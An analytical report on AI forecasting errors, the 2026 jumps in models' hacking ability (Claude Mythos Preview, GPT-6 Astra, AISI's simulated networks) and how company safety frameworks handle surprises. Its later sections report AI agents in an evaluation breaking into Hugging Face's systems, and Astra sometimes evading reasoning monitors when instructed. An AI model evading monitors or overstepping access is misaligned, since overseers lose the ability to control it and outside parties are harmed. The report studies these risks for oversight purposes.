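The same expectation may have lowered the forecast for OpenAI's rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk. Respondents gave a 30% chance that it would rise from medium to high, and it did. But they gave a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would rise, even though OpenAI had as much reason to keep that one low, so most of the error in the first forecast probably came from what respondents believed about the models.

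### Do the misses show a general bias?

People write forecasting questions about things they can measure, and companies find measurable tasks easiest to improve. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Question writers also prefer benchmarks that models still mostly fail, since a nearly solved one leaves little to predict. Scores on these benchmarks are at the bottom of the S-curve, where forecasts that add a constant number of points are too low.

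A list of resolved forecasts is therefore a poor sample of everything AI might do. Work that is harder to score has gone worse. Wiblin describes an AI that manages a café in Stockholm, where it hires the staff and orders the supplies. The café began with $18,000 and had $2,000 left two months later. On a newer test that imitates a month of office work, the best model fully completed about 3% of the tasks. Few people had made forecasts about either, so these results don't show that anyone overestimated AI. Wiblin points out that nobody has a good way to tell whether AI is improving faster on tidy tasks or on messy ones.

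The number of misses also makes the evidence of bias look stronger than it is. If 20 forecasts were independent and unbiased, all 20 would be too low about one time in a million. But when their errors have an average correlation of r, n forecasts carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 forecasts are equivalent to about two independent ones.

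A correlation that high is plausible for benchmarks, because Epoch AI is confident that its index tracks one underlying factor. When that factor rises faster than expected, many forecasts are too low at once.

Counting the separate surprises is more informative, and there have been roughly three: the jump on MATH in 2022, the faster trend from 2024, and the further acceleration that METR reported in November 2026. An unbiased forecaster would see three surprises in a row all land on the fast side one time in eight. Alexander found that as many milestones in the earlier 2016 survey of AI researchers arrived late as early. Together, this is some evidence of bias, but much less than the long list of misses suggests.

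The other possible explanation is overconfidence, which leads people to predict too much progress as well as too little. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) wrote that many people he talks to are very confident about AI's future and would have been just as confident five years earlier. He thinks they forget both what they once considered impossible and which problems they expected AI to solve easily that it still hasn't solved.

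Some forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by then, and about 0.6% did. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that a group called HOC would have AGI by the same date, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks that prediction as false.

Bio Anchors also had narrow intervals, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as most forecasters now expect. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticized it for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress, when a range would have shown how uncertain the final date was. Overconfidence made many misses look more surprising than they should have, but it can't explain why most benchmark forecasts were too low.

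### Should the next forecast be raised?

The case for raising it is that the misses continued after forecasters had been warned. Cotra knew the record well but still forecast too little progress in January 2026, and the expert panel did so again that spring. Forecasters' revisions also support raising it. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because the forecast should already include any foreseeable change. In 2022, Cotra moved her date for human-level AI from the 2050s to about 2040, and she has probably moved it earlier since, which suggests that she reacted too slowly to the evidence.

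Other forecasters show no such pattern. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, reminding readers that it had promised to update in both directions. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

A planner who raises a forecast like Todd's would correct the same error twice. If Ann, in the invented example at the start, learns to add ten points to her own forecasts, a planner who adds another ten will be ten points too high. It is safer to work out what pace a forecast assumes. The panel's spring forecast for the time horizon implied a doubling every seven months, so it still relied on the old trend. Cotra's January forecast implied a doubling about every six months.

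Corrections can also overshoot. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026, for example, may prove too high. Wiblin had the opposite experience with mathematics. A year or two ago he thought AI might be about to transform the subject, and by July 2026 he had decided that it hadn't yet. But by October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to recognize a new trend. When Anthropic announced the model in April, the company's version of the capabilities index had risen as much in three months as it usually did in six. Over the next two months, the index returned to its earlier pace. Wiblin thought Anthropic had probably trained an unusually large model ahead of schedule, in which case ordinary progress would follow the jump. Anyone who had doubled their forecasts in April would have looked wrong in July, but closer to right in November,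 when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

The main reason to expect slower progress is that companies may run short of computing power. Wiblin notes that AI has been taking chips and memory from other uses, such as phones and games, and that much less will be left to take by about 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* puts the shortage at around 2028. It adds that better algorithms may depend on computing power more than its author had assumed, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

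That dependence makes a large difference. The 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective computation is the product of 3.6-fold growth in computing power and 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. If growth in computing power fell to 1.9-fold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, effective computation would still grow at about three-quarters of its present rate. If efficiency growth also slowed by half, effective computation would grow at half its present rate.

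*AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, argues that companies can't keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly, because the method uses computing power inefficiently. It also lists a lack of data among the reasons companies had put off training much larger models from scratch. Wiblin's account suggests that Anthropic has since trained one anyway, overcoming this obstacle within months.

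These limits matter most for forecasts about 2028 and later, and are a reason to widen those forecasts toward slower progress. For 2027, extending the recent trend is the more natural starting point. Astral Codex Ten defended such extensions to a skeptical reader by pointing to the long-running trends in computer chips, solar panels and American GDP. It added that someone with no idea whether a trend will slow, hold or speed up might give each a one-third chance, which makes the chance of progress at least as fast as the trend two-thirds.

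Forecasters at the end of 2026 again have to choose between two trends. If the pace since 2024 continues, the best models will gain about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2027. If the whole industry speeds up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, they will gain about 27. A forecast of 20 would be off by about six or seven points either way, as the halfway forecasts of early 2025 were. A planner would learn more from a forecast that gives both figures and the probability of each.

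## How much warning came before the capability jumps of 2026?

The largest jumps in AI hacking ability in 2026 came two to six months after the first clear signs of them. Those signs appeared in weaker models and did not show when the next jump would happen. The new models already had the ability by the time anyone tested them.

Three cases have dates precise enough to measure the warning: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in August, and a series of simulated company networks on which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models. All three concern cybersecurity, so they are weak evidence about how much warning would precede a jump in another field, such as biology.

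### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave a small group of technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

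Anyone who had planned by the existing trend would have expected a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview around November. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Outside hacking, Mythos Preview also nearly reached the time horizon that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected for the end of the year.

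The index mostly measures exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. After the announcement, 21 large organizations recorded serious flaws at 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it unaided. In curl, a heavily checked code library that people had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

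Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. If so, part of the danger existed before April, but there was no warning because the benchmarks for that skill were either saturated or missing.

The clearest early sign of the jump in exploitation was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, about two months before Mythos Preview. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Opus 4.6 as a notable jump in its own right. On an AISI simulation of a 32-step attack, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22. There were weaker signs a year before the jump. Until April 2025, no model could solve any of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

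In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz, like Wiblin, attributed the jump partly to the model's larger size. A company knows months in advance that it is training a larger model, while the public usually finds out when the model appears.

Even after the announcement, tests were slow to show how strong the model was. Some evaluators had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, so skeptics could reasonably doubt that there had been a jump. The model finished AISI's simulated attack in only three of ten attempts, so *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a guide to Anthropic's documentation, goes too far in claiming that it saturated every existing test of offensive hacking. But Epoch AI could measure the gap between the two companies' models only after researchers released harder benchmarks.

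On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking, and Claude Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Project Glasswing had therefore given its members a nine-week head start. One member, the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that AI models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, so nine weeks was long enough to find many flaws, but probably too short to repair them everywhere. In June, Epoch AI still thought that wide access to such abilities would force companies to patch their software much faster.

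### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI described its response to GPT-6 Astra in a series of posts, which give most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases its first model rated High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical |
| Early August | Internal tests show a large advance in Astra's hacking ability |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out the Critical level |
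| 7 August | It announces this and pauses some work on Astra |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts that run |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

OpenAI's tests gave it almost no warning that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites results from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal. The results that first suggested Astra was near this level also suggested it might have passed it. OpenAI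 was already training and using the model internally, so Astra could have had these capabilities for some time before evaluators checked.

OpenAI had earlier signs from other models. Its own models had been at the High level for six months, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview four months before. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark run by the security company Irregular, requires a model to carry out a complete attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 37%, according to Epoch AI. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 47% for early September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 59% for Astra, up from 27% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two results are weak evidence for a trend, but extrapolating from them would still have given OpenAI warning of a large part of the rise.

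Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was uneven in Irregular's tests against real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges to Sol's 14%, and 39% of the hard ones to Sol's 17%. Neither model solved any in the hardest category.

OpenAI stopped internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success.) Smaller training runs then resumed under tighter controls, but many other Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra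 model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

The Astra results were only part of the reason for the pause. Some weeks earlier, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the two-week pause after this incident and says it was meant to harden the training systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tightened its controls once because of the incident and again because of Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident in particular, but without it the company would probably have begun some of this work later.

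Most of the internal safeguards were new. Before August, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and evaluation in which a model used tools. It now did so for all its strongest models and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI also disconnected risky work from the internet, encrypted stored copies of Astra, and tested each version's behavior before employees could use it widely.

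Protections against misuse by customers were further along because OpenAI had strengthened them with each release since February. When testers used prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for harmful hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version also refuses advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack for a known flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*.

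OpenAI released Astra 28 days after concluding that the model might be at the Critical level of its framework, which requires safeguards during development as well as after release. The safeguards were in place before the public release, but only after OpenAI already had the model.

The monitors, one of the new safeguards, may also become less effective. They rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But in other tests it was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules, so OpenAI has little evidence that Astra tends to evade monitoring without being told to.

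### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

AISI has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and makes its tests harder as models improve. Its simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, require a model to carry out a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

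In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of its test networks. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The model could not finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. Epoch AI reports that the version Anthropic gave to Glasswing members later finished Cooling Tower, also in three of ten attempts.

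AISI recognized in April that networks without defenses would soon be too easy a test to tell the best models apart. It planned harder ones, including some with live monitoring and staff who respond during the attack. One result, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI did not plan a route into this network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

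From 10 to 13 November, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. The model took over Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

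AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, when the best model only sometimes beat the weaker network.

The test was easier than attacking a real company with similar protections. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. Zero Energy also lacked the live defenders AISI had planned in April, so these tests don't yet show how the models would fare against them.

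Zero Energy, one of AISI's harder networks, came too late to provide any warning about GPT-6 Astra. AISI began these networks after April and Zero Energy took five months, so it could hardly have been ready before OpenAI released the model on 3 September. AISI published the results 89 days after the release. The National Cyber Security Centre then told organizations to reassess their defenses against an ability that already existed in a public product, though behind OpenAI's safeguards.

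### Pretraining loss as an early sign

A company can measure a model's general strength before it tests for hacking. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text by giving a probability to every possible next piece. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct piece, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

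*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November, reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the data. They estimated that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

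The bend came roughly two months before Mythos Preview and six months before the Astra results, but OpenAI could not have seen it clearly in February. Cotra and colleagues could place it because they had the later models, whereas in early spring only one or two results would have been below the old line. People outside the company could not see it until 80 days after Astra's release. Pachocki explains that OpenAI hesitated to publish the figures because competitors can see from them where it stands.

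The acceleration may also be partly a one-time catch-up. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. This fits the pattern Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward. If gw is right, the steep part will end once the backlog is used up. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes only that pretraining has not stopped improving, which the data support whether or not gw is right.

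Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may affect the comparison, and the sample of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible.

A more serious limitation is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Someone tracking only loss would have missed the previous acceleration, the arrival of reasoning models. The opposite may be happening now. METR researchers are trying to explain why loss has broken its trend when two broad capability indexes have not, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s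 perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written Swedish news report.

A lower loss also does not show which abilities will come with it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore use loss to decide to run its hacking tests early, but not to predict what those tests will find.

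### Did the tests give notice?

In the table, warning time runs from the first clear sign of an ability in a weaker model to the earliest date by which a stronger model is known to have had it.

| Ability | Clear sign in a weaker model | Stronger model had it by | Warning | Safeguards ready by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws as well as Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6, February | 7 April | About two months | Restricted access, but few repairs to other companies' software |
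| Critical hacking ability | OpenAI's first High-rated model, February | 6 August | About six months | Refusals of harmful requests, but incomplete isolation and monitoring inside OpenAI |
| Taking over a hardened network | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 3 September | About five months | OpenAI's release safeguards, but no network able to test for the ability |

Partial progress on attacks gave more warning than completed attacks did. If a model has a 90% chance of getting through each step of a 32-step attack, it finishes about 3% of its attempts. At 96% per step it finishes 27%, and at 99% it finishes 72%. The average number of steps completed before the first failure rises more evenly, from roughly 9 to 18 to 27. An evaluator who records only whether the attack succeeds will see almost nothing and then a sudden jump, but counting steps shows the model getting closer. AISI's step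 counts for Opus 4.6 gave this kind of warning.

Six months would have been enough for much of what OpenAI did in August, since it finished the main safeguards within about four weeks of the Astra results, though the Hugging Face incident had prompted some of the work earlier. OpenAI had the time but started most of the internal work after the danger had arrived. AISI began building harder tests as soon as The Last Ones was solved, and still finished too late.

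Restricting access was the one safeguard that needed almost no preparation, because Anthropic could choose not to release Mythos Preview. But a restriction helps only until another company offers a similar model, and GPT-5.5 was already close in capability to the early version of Mythos Preview. Restricting access also does nothing about the risks of a company's own use of its model, the area where OpenAI was least prepared.

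## What do company safety frameworks do when a model is stronger than expected?

Most company safety frameworks set out what must happen once a model is dangerous, but not how early the company must start preparing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise stronger safeguards for stronger models, but none specifies how far below the dangerous level a warning should be triggered or how many months of preparation to allow. If a model turns out stronger than expected, the company's executives mostly decide what to do.

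### How large must a safety buffer be?

A company that tests its models periodically may notice late that one has passed the alert threshold. In the worst case the model passes it the day after a test, and the company finds out only at the next one. It then still has to build the safeguard. The safety buffer has to cover both periods:

buffer = speed of progress × (time between tests + preparation time)

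Suppose a company tests every three months, needs six months to prepare, and its models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To cover all nine months, the buffer must be 14 × 9/12, or 10.5 points. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, its models use up that buffer in 4.5 months. Up to three months may pass before the next test, leaving as little as 1.5 months for six months of work.

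The table repeats the calculation for other testing intervals, always with six months of preparation.

| Time between tests | Buffer needed at 14 points a year | Warning from that buffer at 28 points a year | Buffer needed at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.2 points | 2.5 to 3.5 months | 16.3 points |
| 3 months | 10.5 points | 1.5 to 4.5 months | 21 points |
| 6 months | 14 points | 0 to 6 months | 28 points |

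More frequent tests can't solve the problem alone. Even a company that tested every day would get only 4.5 months' warning from a 10.5-point buffer at the doubled speed. It would also have to lower its alert threshold or start work on the safeguard before any alert.

### Google: alert thresholds without a stated size

Of the three companies, only Google uses alert thresholds in its framework. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to these levels, and sets an alert threshold below each one.

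If progress is so fast that the safety buffer is no longer adequate, Google "may run early warning evaluations more frequently or adjust alert thresholds". This clause was already in version 2 of its framework, from February 2025. These measures are the right response to faster progress, but "may" makes them optional, and Google doesn't specify how fast progress would have to be for it to act.

Google also doesn't give the size of the buffer. It describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, meant to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. A buffer designed only for this covers the time between tests but not the time needed to prepare. With tests every three months and progress of 14 points a year, it would be 3.5 points instead of 10.5, and the alert could come just as the model became dangerous.

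When a model passes an alert threshold, Google assesses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. But if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

Google tests models when they change rather than on a fixed schedule. It does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine its earlier reasoning. To see whether they have, it checks various versions of a model after each round of post-training. Faster progress should therefore lead to more tests. The weakness is that external release is the only firm deadline for the first full assessment, and a company can use a model internally for months before that.

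Version 3.1 of Google's framework added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower levels for significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk that it will undermine human control, including when Google's own staff use it. These levels should make Google start some safeguards earlier, but none of them covers hacking, the ability that jumped in 2026.

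If safeguards aren't ready, Google does not release the model externally. For hacking and other kinds of misuse, it can still develop the model and use it internally without them, as long as it judges the model adequately secured against theft. Google may also wait until a model reaches a critical level before choosing specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate which ones will suit future models. It applies some safeguards before that point as part of normal development (Google DeepMind, 2025). The final decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify further.

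### OpenAI: a halt at the Critical level

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, and a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It also requires them while a Critical model is being developed, even if it never plans to release the model.

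OpenAI tests every frontier model before release but sets no fixed interval for testing. It also tests agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance, and minor updates if they turn out to be unexpectedly strong. The last rule directly covers surprises, but it applies only after someone notices that an update is stronger than expected.

Under OpenAI's framework, if forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company tests an intermediate version during development. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", without waiting for a formal finding. But OpenAI does not define "likely" or say how many months ahead it will look. If its forecasts were too low, as most benchmark forecasts have been, it could keep this promise and still start too late.

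The strongest rule in OpenAI's framework applies at the Critical level, where the company must halt further development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. Specifying a safeguard is quicker than building one, but a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI can't resume work with a plan alone. OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

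In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, it was still describing the update as future work. In September OpenAI explained that it had worked out stricter safety requirements for its larger training runs while those runs were on hold. The halt rule works in such a case because it doesn't depend on a forecast, but the company has to decide what the Critical safeguards are while its most valuable project is paused.

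A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. As a safety margin, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when tests can't rule that out. With Astra, this allowed OpenAI to tighten controls nearly four weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. The margin compensates for uncertain tests, but it does not make OpenAI act before a model comes close to the threshold. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, and a sudden gain in ability could be one of them.

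OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. Astra reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it. The High threshold requires AI to automate hackers' work, and the critique objected that AI might make human hackers far more effective before then. It also found the framework unclear about how much proof of safety would be enough. The critic was less worried about misuse, because a company can withdraw a model once small-scale misuse appears. However, withdrawing a model from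 customers does not address dangers inside the company.

### Anthropic: reports instead of alarms

Anthropic revised its framework four times between April and July. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy sets no fixed interval for tests and no alert thresholds. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

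A report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Readers could be relying on information seven months old just before the next report. At 14 points a year, models gain about 8 points in seven months, or about 16 if the rate of progress doubles.

Anthropic also publishes risk analyses between reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed. It does the same when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research than earlier models. In the second case, it must publish within 30 days of reaching that conclusion, which may be well after the model gained the ability.

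These analyses respond to sudden gains only after the gains have arrived. They also don't have to cover hacking. Anthropic's four capability thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, though these thresholds would not have required it to.

Anthropic sets out its plans for better safeguards in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose target dates the company describes as public goals and not "hard commitments". One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that would work at least as well as paying outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this on 6 October, nearly three months before the target of 1 January 2027.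 The company had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Such goals get work started early, but their target dates stay the same when models improve faster than expected.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, approve each Risk Report and the decisions that follow from it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. They may receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so executives can decide before the review is finished.

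### When does progress itself count as too fast?

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because such AI could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

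Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and better methods triple what each unit of computing can achieve, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, a single year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

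Anthropic compares the current speed of progress with what it would have expected and with the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It counts an expected doubling of speed as well as an observed one, so it could act before the acceleration happens.

OpenAI's corresponding Critical threshold is further away. One sign is a superhuman AI research scientist. The other is a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. At that pace, models would advance about three generations in three months before OpenAI could confirm this second sign. Google's lower threshold requires that AI has already made progress "substantially" faster than in the past, but Google gives no figure.

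In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate's range of uncertainty includes Anthropic's twofold threshold but is far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold, so the definitions matter a great deal. The same month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

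Anthropic admits that "dramatic acceleration" has been hard to define, and it reworded the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress stays level or slows, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools. For example, AI might double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. If the shortage then ended, progress could double abruptly without any earlier alarm. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add an earlier or more easily measured threshold, but has not yet done so.

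### The dispute over Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy had most of the provisions that the current one lacks. In it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the general promise in February 2026.

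| | Version 1, September 2023 | Version 2, October 2024 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | No fixed interval |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold effective compute | No fixed size | No fixed size |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | No training or release | Delay required only in certain competitive situations |

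Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing power. If it grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months. With tests every three months, Anthropic would have had at least 6.8 months' warning. If it grows 81-fold a year, the buffer lasts 4.9 months, and the warning would have been at least 1.9 months.

At that speed, capabilities could cross the whole buffer between tests held every six months. The fourfold-growth rule would require a test after 3.8 months, with 1.1 months of the buffer left. Tying tests to progress therefore gives some protection when a fixed schedule fails, though in this example 1.1 months is still too short to put most safeguards in place.

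Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter schedule had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The company also disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days late, and that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It dropped the sixfold figure because researchers could not reliably predict how much stronger a model would become with more computing power.

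In 2024, Anthropic thought the missing buffer posed little risk because abilities were growing fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale", which weakens the earlier justification. Uncertainty about the size of the next jump is a reason to specify a buffer and to make it larger.

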